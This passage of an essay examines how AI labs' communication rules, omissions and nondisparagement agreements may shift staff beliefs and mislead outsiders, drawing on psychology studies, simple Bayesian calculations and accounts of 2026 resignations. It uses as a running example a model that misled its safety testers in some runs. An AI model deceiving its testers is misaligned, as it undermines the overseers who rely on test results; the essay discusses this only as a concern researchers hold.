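The bias can also arise when someone addresses a group, as in a talk. Speakers who addressed three people and weren't sure they had been understood showed the bias only if the audience confirmed the message by correctly identifying the person it described. In *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, Liang, Lin and Souma (2021) found that speakers tuned their message to a large audience when they saw it as a coherent group and trusted its judgement, and that the tuning then biased their own impressions. Agreement among listeners can also overcome a speaker's initial distrust. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins report that German speakers had shown little bias after addressing a single Turkish listener, but showed it after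 addressing three Turks who all held the same opinion.

Researchers have replicated the basic finding many times since 1978, including with filmed behaviour and with eyewitnesses who retell an incident. However, much of this work comes from Higgins, Echterhoff and their collaborators. Experiments with about 65 people also give only rough estimates, so the effect's existence is more certain than its size.

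Older research looked at people who argue for something they don't believe. In the induced-compliance method, researchers get participants to write an essay against their own opinion and make some of them feel free to refuse. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who write freely feel uncomfortable about contradicting themselves and change their opinion to fit the essay, while people under orders have an excuse and don't need to change theirs. If so, a polite request from a communications team would do more to change a researcher's mind than a direct order. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) tested this in several laboratories and found no significant difference in attitudes between people with more choice and people with less. Those who wrote against their own view did end up with different attitudes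 from those who wrote on a neutral subject, so arguing the other side may still change people's opinions. But the effect doesn't seem to depend on their freedom to refuse, which was central to the theory.

### Leaving something out

Recalling one fact can make a related fact harder to recall. Suppose a woman learns a list of fruits and vegetables and then practises recalling "apple", but not "orange" or any of the vegetables. Later she will remember "apple" best, but she will remember "orange" less well than the vegetables, although she practised neither. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. The usual explanation is that "orange" competes with "apple" when she tries to recall a fruit, so she has to suppress "orange".

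The same thing can happen to people who only listen. In *Silence Is Not Golden*, Cuc, Hirst and Koppel (2007) had pairs of people study material, then had one person recall part of it aloud while the other listened. They used word pairs in one experiment and stories in another, and in a third they let the two people talk freely. In all three, both speakers and listeners later had more trouble remembering related material that the speaker had left out. With the word pairs, this happened to listeners who had checked the speaker's accuracy but not to those who had attended to how fluently she spoke, probably because the latter weren't silently recalling the words along with her.

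*Forgetting Our Personal Past* (Stone, Barnier and colleagues, 2012) reports the same result for personal memories, which are closer to a safety researcher's worries than word lists are. In the first experiment, 24 pairs of strangers each supplied 30 memories per person in response to cues such as "happy" or "horrified". On another day, both members of a pair studied one person's memories. The speaker then recalled some of them aloud, three times each, while the listener rated how relevant each was to herself. After a ten-minute puzzle, both tried to recall everything. Other experiments used couples, or replaced the controlled practice with a conversation of about five minutes.

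The table gives the share of memories that speakers and listeners recalled in three of the experiments by Stone and colleagues. A "related" memory came from the same cue as one the speaker had mentioned.

| Pairs and setting | Mentioned | Left out, related | Left out, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, controlled practice | 71% | 30% | 56% |
| Couples, controlled practice | 70% | 29% | 55% |
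| Strangers, free conversation | 70% | 22% | 57% |

People were about half as likely to recall a memory if the speaker had mentioned others like it. This effect did not clearly depend on whether the memory was happy or horrifying, or on whether it belonged to the person trying to recall it. So a researcher may forget a worry even if it is her own and it upsets her.

These percentages probably overstate how much people forget outside a laboratory. Participants had 60 seconds for each cue, and some may have started with the memories they had just rehearsed and run out of time. A hint may also bring back a memory that doesn't come to mind in a minute. In *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation* (Coman, Manier and Hirst, 2009), people discussed how they had spent 11 September 2001. The conversations made unmentioned details less accessible, but Stone and colleagues point out that people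 took longer to recognise those details, not that they had forgotten them. Abel and Bäuml (2015) also cite research in which recalling part of some material helped people remember the rest.

The effect of leaving something out depends a lot on what the speaker is thinking at the time. *Toward a Science of Silence*, a review of research on silence and memory, separates silences in which people privately remember the missing material from those in which they don't. Private remembering seems to help preserve a memory. In the experiment with strangers, listeners who had said nothing later recalled 74% of the memories the speaker had mentioned and 61% of the unrelated ones. Hearing the memories aloud must have helped, but people can clearly keep a memory fresh without speaking.

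### Being forbidden to say it

A ban can instead make people feel drawn to an option or opinion because someone has tried to take it away from them. Psychologists call this reactance.

In 1973, Worchel and Arnold tested the effect of censorship on students who had come to hear a recorded speech. The experimenter told them that a group had censored it. The students then wanted to hear the speech more, and their opinions moved towards its position even though they hadn't heard any of its arguments. This happened whether or not they liked the censoring group.

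In another part of the experiment, the experimenter said he had decided to overrule the censor and play the speech. Students who liked the censoring group then became less keen to hear the speech and moved away from the speech's position. With no ban left to resist, they apparently took the group's disapproval as a reason to think the speech was wrong.

*The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (Worchel, Arnold and Baker, 1975) describes that study and reports a larger one, with 187 students in the final analysis. One speech argued that police should never be allowed on university campuses, which most students disagreed with. The other argued that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which most accepted. The censor was either the campus YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing group they disliked. To make the censor seem expert, the experimenter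 told some students that it had just finished a two-year study of the subject.

Students rated their opinions from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree). Without censorship, the average for the police speech was 16.4. It fell to between 11 and 12.4 if the censor was disliked, or liked but not an expert. In these cases, stopping students from hearing the speech was enough to move their average opinion from clear disagreement to nearly neutral. Opinions on mixed dormitories also moved towards the speech, from 7.2 to about 5, regardless of who had censored it.

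The exception was when a censor that was both liked and expert blocked a speech that students already disagreed with. They became less interested in hearing it, and their average opinion was 17.5, slightly further from the speech's position than without censorship, although the difference could be chance. These students didn't think the YM-YWCA had a better reason for its decision than other students did, so Worchel and colleagues doubted that a censor could win people over by explaining itself.

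Staff at an AI company would often like it and see it as an expert, because they chose to work there and it has test results that few outsiders have seen. But the exception for liked experts applied only to people who already disagreed with the banned message. Students who agreed with the speech on dormitories became more convinced even when a liked expert had censored it. In three of the four situations in which the YM-YWCA was the censor, students also liked the organization less afterwards.

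All these students had lost the chance to hear something, whereas our researcher already knows what the company doesn't want her to say. Being unable to say it might annoy her more, because the loss is personal, or less, because nobody is hiding anything from her. Studies of people told to express a view are closer to her case, but their results are mixed. In 1968 Sensenig and Brehm reported that people who had to write in support of the side they preferred tended to turn against it if they thought the decision had ignored their preference. *The effect of implied threats to behavioural freedoms*, a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, used the same procedure, but its main analysis did not support the idea that people move away from a message that threatens their freedom.

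Staff who are forbidden to mention something can still think about it. A researcher who finds her worry unpleasant may try to put it out of her mind, but trying hard to forget it may make her more likely to remember it. In a 1987 experiment, Daniel Wegner and his colleagues asked students to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear. The students thought of it anyway. Afterwards, when they were free to think about the bear, they did so more often than students who had been free to think about it from the start. BioSpace's *The Complex Relationship Between Memory and Silence* uses the same example to make the point that people don't necessarily forget what they don't talk about.

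### What the ten talks would do

The effect of repeating the agreed line would depend on who is listening and why the researcher is speaking. Suppose she speaks mostly at conferences, to other safety researchers she respects, who seem pleased with the company's testing. Several tell her afterwards that they found the talk reassuring. These conditions are close to those in which the Cologne students' memories shifted, and she would come to remember the test results as somewhat better than they were. If she speaks mainly to politicians or customers, or only because her manager insists, she is more like the participants who wrote for a board member or for money, and her memory should stay fairly accurate. A hostile question from the floor might even help keep it accurate, because she would learn from it that the audience doesn't share the view she has just expressed.

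On this evidence, a cynic who repeats the company's line for money may keep a more accurate view than a colleague who wants to agree with her audience. Critics of AI companies often assume instead that pay and pressure corrupt what researchers believe. But a small payment for one description isn't much like a salary and $2 million of equity. Someone who depends on a company for years may start to trust it and want to share its view, and then she is no longer speaking only for the money.

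Leaving out the worry would affect her differently. She describes several tests in every talk, and the tests in which the model misled people belong to the same subject. In the experiments, people had the most trouble recalling omitted material when it was related to what had been said. If she also worried about poor security at the company's offices, which her talks never mention, that worry should fade less. A talk that covers half of the testing may therefore harm her memory of the other half more than a talk about something else entirely. But if she thinks "and we never found out why" each time she reaches the slide on deception, she rehearses the worry ten times.

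The ban itself should make her more convinced that the worry matters, because she already agreed with the forbidden message. She may also like her employer less. A colleague who trusts the company and thinks the worry is overblown would be like the students who heard that an expert they liked had censored the police speech. He probably wouldn't move towards her view, and might become less curious about it.

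These effects act on different things, so they don't simply cancel out. She could become more suspicious of the company while forgetting the details that would justify her suspicion. She would then feel strongly that the release was premature but struggle to explain why, which would make it hard to persuade anyone. Or she could keep the same opinion but remember the results as milder than they were, as the participants with explicit instructions did. When a colleague challenged her, she would have less to say in her defence and might reasonably give way.

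The balance may depend on how the company restricts her speech. An email that says "do not mention deception" is plainly a restriction, and she can resent it. But if the communications team gives her good slides, and everyone else at the company describes the testing in the same words, she may not notice that she has lost any freedom. She would then feel no reactance, while repetition and omission would still affect her beliefs. This is a guess that combines several kinds of experiment, none of which tested all three conditions on the same people. If it is right, a company that wants to preserve its researchers' independent judgement should worry more about its polished slides than about its explicit bans.

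### Ten minutes and two years

The most obvious problem with applying these experiments to her is that they covered such short periods. The Cologne students had known about Michael for less than an hour, and the speakers in the memory experiments took their final test after a ten-minute puzzle. Even the two-week delay that Higgins and Rholes used is short compared with two years of talks.

How much a speaker's beliefs change depends heavily on whether the effects of repeated talks build up. Suppose the researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the misleading behaviour is a sign of something serious, and each talk lowers her estimate by a twentieth of its current value. After ten talks, her estimate would be 30% × 0.95¹⁰, or about 18%. If only the first talk has any effect, she ends up at 28.5%, a change no one would notice. If the effect wears off in the months between talks,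 she may return to 30%. The experiments give no basis for choosing between these possibilities, because participants described Michael only once.

The subject matter also differs. Participants in the audience-tuning experiments had no reason to care about Michael and hadn't formed an opinion of him before they heard what the listener thought. The researcher spent months on her tests and reached her own conclusion before she saw a slide. Confidence in one's own judgement reduced the bias in the experiments, and an expert should have plenty of it.

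But expertise protects some beliefs better than others. If the model misled its testers in 2% of runs, she can look up that figure, and nothing she says in public will change it. It is much less clear whether 2% is alarming, because that depends on what the model was trying to do, how it will behave once it is more capable, and what other companies are releasing. Reasonable experts disagree about that, much as readers disagreed about whether Michael was adventurous or reckless. A researcher could remember every number correctly and still gradually change her mind about whether the results are alarming, which is the judgement that matters for the release.

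Her daily work is probably her best protection. Participants in the experiments had to rely on memory because they could not reread the essay or check a list. She goes back to work the day after each talk, and if the next model also misleads its testers, she will see it in her results, which makes the problem hard to forget. Staff who give many talks and run few tests, such as executives and policy specialists, have less of this protection and are probably more prone to believing their own presentations.

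She can also learn from the same work that she was wrong. A colleague might find a harmless explanation for the misleading answers, and by the tenth talk she might sincerely think the release was fine. She might not be able to tell whether the explanation changed her mind or she gradually adopted the agreed line. A dated note from before the first talk, recording what she believed and the results that led her to believe it, would at least let her check whether she had since learned something or had just stopped thinking about the problem.

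She loses that protection when she leaves. She has to return her laptop, as OpenAI's exit letter required, and under her confidentiality agreement the test results and probably her note stay with the company. She has to write her essay from the company's published reports and her memory. By then she may be free to criticise the release, but she has spent two years practising the company's account of it.

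## What colleagues and outsiders learn from silence

Suppose the researcher leaves with her memory and opinion unchanged but never writes the essay. Other people may still get the wrong idea about the model, because they notice that someone who would know about a problem hasn't mentioned one.

### Five silent former employees

Drawing conclusions from silence is often sensible. If five people who worked on a model's safety tests have left the company and none has complained, the tests may well have gone fine. An outsider's confidence should depend on how likely the five would have been to speak up about a bad result.

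She can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Say she starts with a 20% chance that the model has a serious problem. Each of the five would speak about a real problem with probability q, they decide independently, and nobody raises false alarms. If there is a problem, the chance that all five stay silent is (1 − q)⁵. If there isn't one, they are certain to stay silent. After hearing nothing, she should put the chance of a problem at

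0.2 × (1 − q)⁵ / [0.2 × (1 − q)⁵ + 0.8]

If q is 0.5, this comes to about 0.8%, and she can more or less stop worrying. If all five signed a nondisparagement clause that cuts q to 0.05, it comes to about 16%, not far below her starting estimate.

An outsider who has never heard of the clause will do the first calculation and arrive at 0.8% instead of 16%, because she is reasoning correctly from the wrong value for q. Any ban on criticism deprives people of what former staff would have told them, but a secret ban also leads them to take the silence as good news, which is why the secrecy term in OpenAI's exit agreements mattered so much. If she suspects a ban and thinks there is a 50% chance that all five signed such a clause, her estimate should rise to about 9%.

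The 0.8% estimate is probably too low even without a clause, because former colleagues talk to each other and may keep quiet for the same reason. If the five would either all speak or all stay silent, their silence is no stronger evidence than one person's, and the estimate falls only to 11%.

People may also be too trusting of silence, even when they know that someone could be withholding information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to disclose private information to others. These senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. The senders were free to speak, so they resemble a company withholding a bad test result more than a former employee under contract. But the public gets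 very little feedback about AI companies, since it may learn years later, or never, what was withheld.

We could tell an outsider about the clause to find out whether her confidence comes from evidence about the model or from the silence. She should become much more worried if she was relying on the silence, but the news should make little difference if the published test results had persuaded her.

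We can also watch what people say once a company lifts its restrictions. Jacob Hilton signed the Right to Warn letter under his own name within two weeks of OpenAI's message releasing former staff from their nondisparagement agreements. That fits the idea that the agreements had been hiding criticism, although the publicity around them may also have prompted him.

### Nondisparagement canaries

If former staff say publicly whether they are free to criticise, outsiders can use a different q for each person. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed this in 2024. In the example, if two of the five say they are free and still report no problem, the outsider can lower her estimate from 16% to about 5%.

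*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised particular concern about former employees whose new jobs might involve judging the company. Its first version reported at least 12 working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. They included Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of its British counterpart.

Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute soon replied that they had never signed, and Beth Barnes replied that OpenAI had recently released her. The list's compilers removed all four from their prominent examples. So outsiders can also make the opposite mistake, and suspect that someone is silent because of a contract they never signed.

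Hilton objected that people in policy and evaluation jobs already have a good reason not to criticise particular companies, because they would look partisan. In the formula, q may be low for them with or without a clause, in which case their silence was never strong evidence. He later conceded that the agreements did more damage the more prominent and credible the signer was. That seems right, because people are more likely to rely on a prominent evaluator's silence.

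Another participant in the discussion wanted positive evidence before accusing anyone of a breach of trust. For example, it might emerge that an official who had said something bland about OpenAI probably knew something bad and kept quiet because of the nondisparagement agreement. This is a fair test, but few cases could pass it, because ordinary confidentiality would usually have stopped the official from revealing the same fact.

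Piper thought the low number of canaries was misleading. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the policy changed all told her later that OpenAI had released them, and many others confirmed the same. People who had signed before 2019 didn't reliably get an email, but could get a release by asking. Hilton suggested that former employees may have stayed publicly silent because they were still deciding what to say, didn't want to be associated with a controversy, or had no wish to criticise OpenAI.

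A missing canary is therefore hard to interpret, for the same reason the original silence was. If only one in 20 people without an agreement posts a canary, its absence hardly changes the odds that a particular person is under one. The proposal would work much better if posting were routine, for instance if evaluators had to declare any such agreement when they took the job.

OpenAI had left the mutual nondisparagement agreements in force. Piper guessed that these covered Anthropic's leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI. If she was right, some of OpenAI's main competitors had a contractual reason not to criticise it.

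The proposal also has a legal weakness. Companies that use warrant canaries rely on the government's limited power to make them lie, but a private contract might require a former employee to say falsely that she is free. One of the proposal's defenders replied that it relies only on statements from people who really are free. If Bob and Joe announce their release, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous. OpenAI also seems very unlikely to sue Alice for refusing to lie.

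### Colleagues who each think they are alone

The researcher's colleagues can misread silence too. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately doubt a view but think the others hold it.

*A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) traces the idea to Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Around 1930, Katz surveyed American college students and found that most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities. They kept voting to exclude minorities because they mistakenly believed that most other members objected.

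The same thing happens in groups so small that everyone can see everyone else. In a 1987 study by Miller and McFarland, confused students didn't ask for help because they feared embarrassment, but each assumed that the others kept quiet because they understood. People know their own reasons for staying silent but assume that others are silent because they have no concerns. They also overestimate how much of their worry shows, so a researcher who thinks her doubts are visible will conclude that her calm-looking colleagues have none.

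Suppose 60 of 100 staff think a release was premature, and an executive tells a company meeting that the model was the most thoroughly tested yet. Nobody objects. Each of the 60 knows she kept quiet to avoid annoying her manager, but the other 99 appear to agree with the executive. She may go home thinking she is one of only a handful who consider the release premature.

Message discipline makes staff more likely to misjudge what their colleagues think, because they read the agreed line in colleagues' interviews and posts and may not know which ones the communications team wrote. The choice of speakers can also mislead them. Miller describes research by Klofas and Toch, who found that the most hardline prison guards and prisoners tended to appoint themselves as spokesmen, so both groups seemed more hardline than they were. At an AI company, the people who most enjoy defending its releases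 are probably the ones who volunteer to do it.

Such a false impression can eventually become true. Students at Princeton overestimated how comfortable their peers were with heavy drinking. Over a semester, male students' own attitudes moved towards what they wrongly believed the average student thought. Other people conform only outwardly and feel alienated from the group, as the researcher might.

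None of these studies involved AI companies. Miller also notes that people are generally good at estimating what their peers think, and that researchers have mostly used pluralistic ignorance to explain puzzles after the fact and have rarely predicted where it would occur. So we shouldn't assume that many people in a quiet meeting have doubts they aren't voicing.

One way to check whether the evidence has persuaded staff is to ask them anonymously whether they think the release was premature and what share of their colleagues they think would say so. If it has, few will say the release was premature, and staff's guesses about their colleagues will be about right. In the example, 60% would say it was premature, while the average guess might be 10%. AIWI has invited staff at six AI companies to take an anonymous survey about how their employers manage risk, which would be a good place for these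 questions. AIWI has said it won't compare or rank the companies, so respondents have less reason to make their employer look good.

### Whether open debate is enough

An AI company might answer that its staff argue about everything on internal channels. Those arguments should help, since even one dissenter makes other people much less likely to conform, but they may not be enough on their own.

*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) tested two kinds of discussion on new students at Princeton. Each group watched a short video and then talked about drinking for 20 minutes, and the leaders encouraged everyone to speak openly. In half the groups, the leader explained that students typically overestimate how comfortable their peers are with drinking, and the group discussed why. The other groups talked about making responsible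 personal decisions.

Four to six months later, students who had learned about the misperception reported an average of 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 in the comparison groups. The result was borderline (p = .05), and only 143 of the original 452 students completed the follow-up. Both kinds of group had an open discussion, so the difference seems to come from telling people that they were misjudging each other. However, the comparison groups weren't debating whether campus drinking had gone too far, so a company where staff argue about the release itself might do better than those groups.

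The students' estimates of their peers' comfort improved about equally in both kinds of group. Schroeder and Prentice therefore suspected that discussing misperception had weakened the pressure to conform, without giving students a better idea of the average opinion. A company might get a similar benefit by telling staff that quiet colleagues often have doubts, even if it can't say how many.

Miller adds that meeting more people doesn't help if they are all hiding their opinions. On an internal channel that executives read, the researcher may just see more apparent agreement. Even if she learns that most colleagues share her view, one person could still punish her for saying so, particularly someone who decides her pay.

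The staff letter of July 2026 revealed part of what its signatories thought. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called the letter strong evidence that support for preventing an AI catastrophe was greater than people had thought. Kokotajlo raised his published estimates of how likely governments and companies were to choose a careful path. If two close observers were surprised, some signatories probably were too.

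The letter "Pacing the Frontier" was not a poll, though. thezvi reports a count by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that put the signatories on the first evening at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. One Google DeepMind signatory wrote that he was glad this was "consensus across labs". There may have been a consensus, but 1.9% is too small a share to show it, and a vocal minority can make a group misjudge its own views in either direction. Many of those who didn't sign may not have seen the letter in time, or may have disagreed with it.

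The statement was also easy to sign, because it didn't say whether anyone should slow AI down now, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list signed anonymously, according to a copy saved by the programmer akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. If almost a quarter of signatories hid their names on a statement that chief scientists had signed, a worried employee can't conclude much from a lack of public criticism of a recent launch.

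### When the worried people leave

The average opinion at a company can change without anyone changing their mind. Take a company of 100 people, 30 of whom are worried about its safety practices. Each year 20% of the worried staff leave, along with 5% of the rest, and the company doesn't replace them. After three years the numbers are

worried: 30 × 0.8³ ≈ 15
not worried: 70 × 0.95³ ≈ 60

The worried share has fallen from 30% to about 20% because half of the worried staff left. A manager who compares the two figures might think that a third of them had changed their minds.

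Hiring can matter more than departures because AI companies grow so quickly. If this company grew to 400 people over the same three years and only 10% of its recruits were worried, the worried share would fall to about 12%, ignoring any recruits who left. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* says that people with strong opinions about safety leave, while others never apply because of what they have heard about the company. A lab that pays in equity may also attract people who expect it to do well, and they are probably less worried on average.

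The process can work in the other direction if a worried person moves to a lab she trusts more. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, wrote in his resignation post that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic staff understood the risks but were racing to get there first (Fortune, 2026). He may have been describing the result of several years of this sorting. Sorting could also explain Anthropic's higher share of signatures in July, but so could staff persuading each other or a chief executive who had signed.

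A researcher would have to follow the same people over time to separate the effect of departures from that of persuasion. In the example, everyone who stayed would give the same answer in the third year as in the first, and most of the 25 who left would say in interviews that they had been worried. If persuasion were responsible, individual answers would change.

The July list makes a rough version of this possible, because it gives 867 names with their employers. At least three of them had left by the end of October: Coxon, Sofia Liguori of Google, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI fired. Three is a small number, and it means little without the departure rate of similar colleagues who didn't sign, but anyone with a LinkedIn account could check both groups in a year or two. Signing is an imperfect measure of worry, and some people will leave for a better offer.

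### Critics who never see the claim

People outside a company can correct its mistakes only if they can see what it claims and why. Anthropic, for example, corrected its account of its staff survey during METR's review. If the survey had stayed inside the company, staff might have kept repeating the mistake.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much outside review could matter. Suppose a company's argument that a model is safe contains a serious mistake, and ten colleagues read it. They use the same data and share many assumptions, so each has only a 5% chance of noticing the mistake. The chance that they all miss it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If five outside specialists also read the argument, and each has a 20% chance of spotting the mistake, the chance that everyone misses it falls to about 20%. The mistake can last even if everyone inside is honest, and the colleagues will probably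 feel more confident in the argument because ten people have checked it.

The Right to Warn letter says that confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted in The Hill). The letter is mainly about risks to the public, but the restriction also harms an employee whose concern is mistaken. If she can't describe it to an outside expert, he can't tell her that another lab saw the same behaviour and found a harmless cause. She may stay frightened for years or resign unnecessarily.

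Secrecy also gives staff a reason to ignore the criticism that does reach them. They have seen results that outsiders haven't, so they can tell themselves that a critic with the same data would agree with them. Sometimes that is true, but staff can dismiss a good objection this way as easily as a bad one, and after doing so often enough they may stop checking whether an objection is good.

A company could test this by showing the disputed argument, with its confidential evidence, to several specialists who have no stake in the company and can publish their conclusions. If most of them agree with the staff, the evidence probably persuaded the staff too. If they quickly find a flaw that nobody inside had noticed, the staff agreed partly because they lacked outside criticism. Giving the specialists only the public summary wouldn't settle the question, since they might disagree because they knew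 less.

Barnes has endorsed a less demanding idea of Christiano's, which she described in the discussion of canaries. A company would mark some of its public statements as "underlined", and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions for everyone to see. She thought this would suit promises to halt development when a model reaches a certain level of ability. If the company underlined "we tested this model more thoroughly than any before it", the researcher could add that nobody had found out why the model misled its testers. Outside critics would then know what to ask about, and her colleagues would learn that at least one other person had doubts.

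The company would still have to check the caveats for secrets, which would give it a chance to remove awkward ones. On a team of six, colleagues could also probably guess who had written a caveat. As a member of OpenAI's board, Christiano could now propose the idea there.

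## Have the beliefs of AI lab staff changed?

Nobody seems to have measured what AI researchers privately believed before and after their company limited what they could say. The evidence comes from a few current and former staff who have described their own views or their colleagues', a journalist's off-the-record interviews with some staff, and surveys of government scientists who worked under similar rules. Most of this evidence suggests that people hide their views on how dangerous AI is but don't change them. It is much less clear whether their opinions of their employers have changed.

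### What staff say in private

In his resignation post of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He said he had heard the same people express fear privately. He also told WIRED that colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", as Gonzales reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026).

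Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

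If Coxon is right, years of careful public wording have not convinced these people that the danger is small, because an executive who had come to believe his own press statements would sound as calm in private as in public.

Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior staff give most of the interviews and usually own the most equity, so if repeating a reassuring line changed people's minds, they should be the least worried. But senior staff also see more unreleased results, and some probably joined early because they were already worried, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating the line.

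All four men worked at Anthropic, and three were responding to the same post, which was widely shared in the field, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to four. Coxon had been there for only four months. He had spent longer at OpenAI, but he said executives' true views were harder to discern there because people were more guarded, partly as a result of frequent leaks, according to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

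Axios reported that some people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share listing, while others thought it was a communications blunder. Marketing seems unlikely, because a company would hardly choose to tell investors that it had no plan for controlling its future products. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*, and he still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticised in the same post. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, though he could have misjudged his colleagues.

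In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, cited by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of it. Hubinger's estimate is at least as high, even though it covers only ten years. Working at a lab doesn't seem to have made him less worried than the rest of the field, but as an alignment researcher he was probably more worried than most to begin with, and AI has improved greatly since 2022.

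Lab staff also seem to keep their views about jobs private. In June 2026, the journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Qureshi about hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at leading labs. She asked each what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea, and that they didn't expect many jobs to be left. Sun didn't say how many researchers she interviewed, and some were her friends. Still, if staff commonly expect mass job losses, OpenAI's reported reluctance to publish negative findings on the subject hasn't changed that expectation.

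### Beliefs that make it easier to stay

Hubinger's warning was about AI in general, and he defended his own employer. Even Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. A researcher who had come to believe what her company says about itself could still agree with all of Hubinger's post. The change in her beliefs would show up in narrower judgements, such as whether the last release was premature or whether a rival would have behaved worse.

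Coxon said it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. Marks also lists the belief that other developers are less responsible as one reason people keep building.

This belief is convenient for a lab because it makes building a dangerous technology quickly look like a safety measure. It may also be true, but people who mostly discuss it with colleagues, and can't compare confidential evidence with anyone at OpenAI, would have trouble noticing if they had exaggerated it.

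Fatalism can have a similar effect. Coxon talked to many colleagues before he resigned, and he told TIME that they broadly agreed the industry's path was risky. They stayed because they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. Someone can reach that position by lowering her estimate of what she could achieve by objecting, while still believing the danger is as great as before. A survey question about the probability of catastrophe would not detect that change.

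Coxon didn't say when his colleagues had formed these views. They may have arrived with them.

### People whose views moved while they worked there

Dex Hunter-Torricke, who says he told only "half the story" while writing DeepMind's public messages, had doubts about the technology industry long before he worked at DeepMind. He joined Google in 2011 because he believed in its mission. By 2015, when he was writing speeches for Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook, he was growing sceptical. He told TIME that he had argued with Zuckerberg about whether the world was steadily getting better. He stayed in the industry because he thought he could improve it from the inside. In October 2024 he decided to leave DeepMind, and he went public with his criticism after a year-long noncompete.

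He apparently didn't become an optimist, despite writing optimistic messages for pay for more than ten years. This fits the laboratory experiments in which people who slanted a description for money still remembered the facts accurately.

He says he realised at an AI summit in November 2023 that he had been taken in by the companies' idealistic missions, but he also says he had started to doubt them eight years earlier. Perhaps he lost faith in Facebook and then placed his hopes in DeepMind. He may also remember his doubts as earlier or firmer than they were, and he had a reason to, since he was launching a nonprofit to challenge the industry and thinking of standing for parliament. A DeepMind spokesperson disputed his main point and said the company had always given a balanced account of AI.

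Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, also changed her mind about her employer. She had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would create. When OpenAI introduced advertising, she wrote that this confirmed her "slow realization" that it had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, according to AI for the rest of us' *Time To Resign?*

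Alexander Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned after Google signed its April 2026 deal with the Pentagon. He had spent months urging executives to refuse such terms, written a 25-page proposal for limits on military use, and organised a petition that about 250 colleagues signed. He objected to the deal as strongly at the end of this campaign as at the beginning, but his opinion of DeepMind's leaders worsened. He wouldn't talk to journalists during the campaign, even off the record, so an outsider could easily have mistaken his silence in the press for contentment.

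All three became more critical while they were employed, even though years of hearing the company's line should have made them less so. But all three also left and told the public why. Staff who grow more comfortable with their employer have less reason to resign, and journalists rarely interview people about becoming more content. Resignation essays therefore can't show how often staff come to agree with a company.

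Among those who stayed, Demis Hassabis has at least changed his public position. In 2018 he signed a pledge not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 he co-wrote Google's announcement of new AI principles, which no longer ruled out work on weapons. He has explained the change by saying that the world has become more dangerous and that companies need to work with democratic governments. Events may have persuaded him, as they have many people with no stake in Google. Or he may have accepted a compromise he dislikes, or argued the company's case for so long that he came to believe it. His public statements would probably be much the same in each case.

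### A record made before joining

A few researchers have worried, before joining a lab, that working there would change their beliefs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he distinguishes the danger that a lab will restrict what he says from the danger that it will "distort your views directly".

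He negotiated the restrictions in advance. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also informally tells the communications team what he plans to write about AI. These terms are generous by industry standards, although having to tell the communications team about a critical essay might still make some people hesitate to write one.

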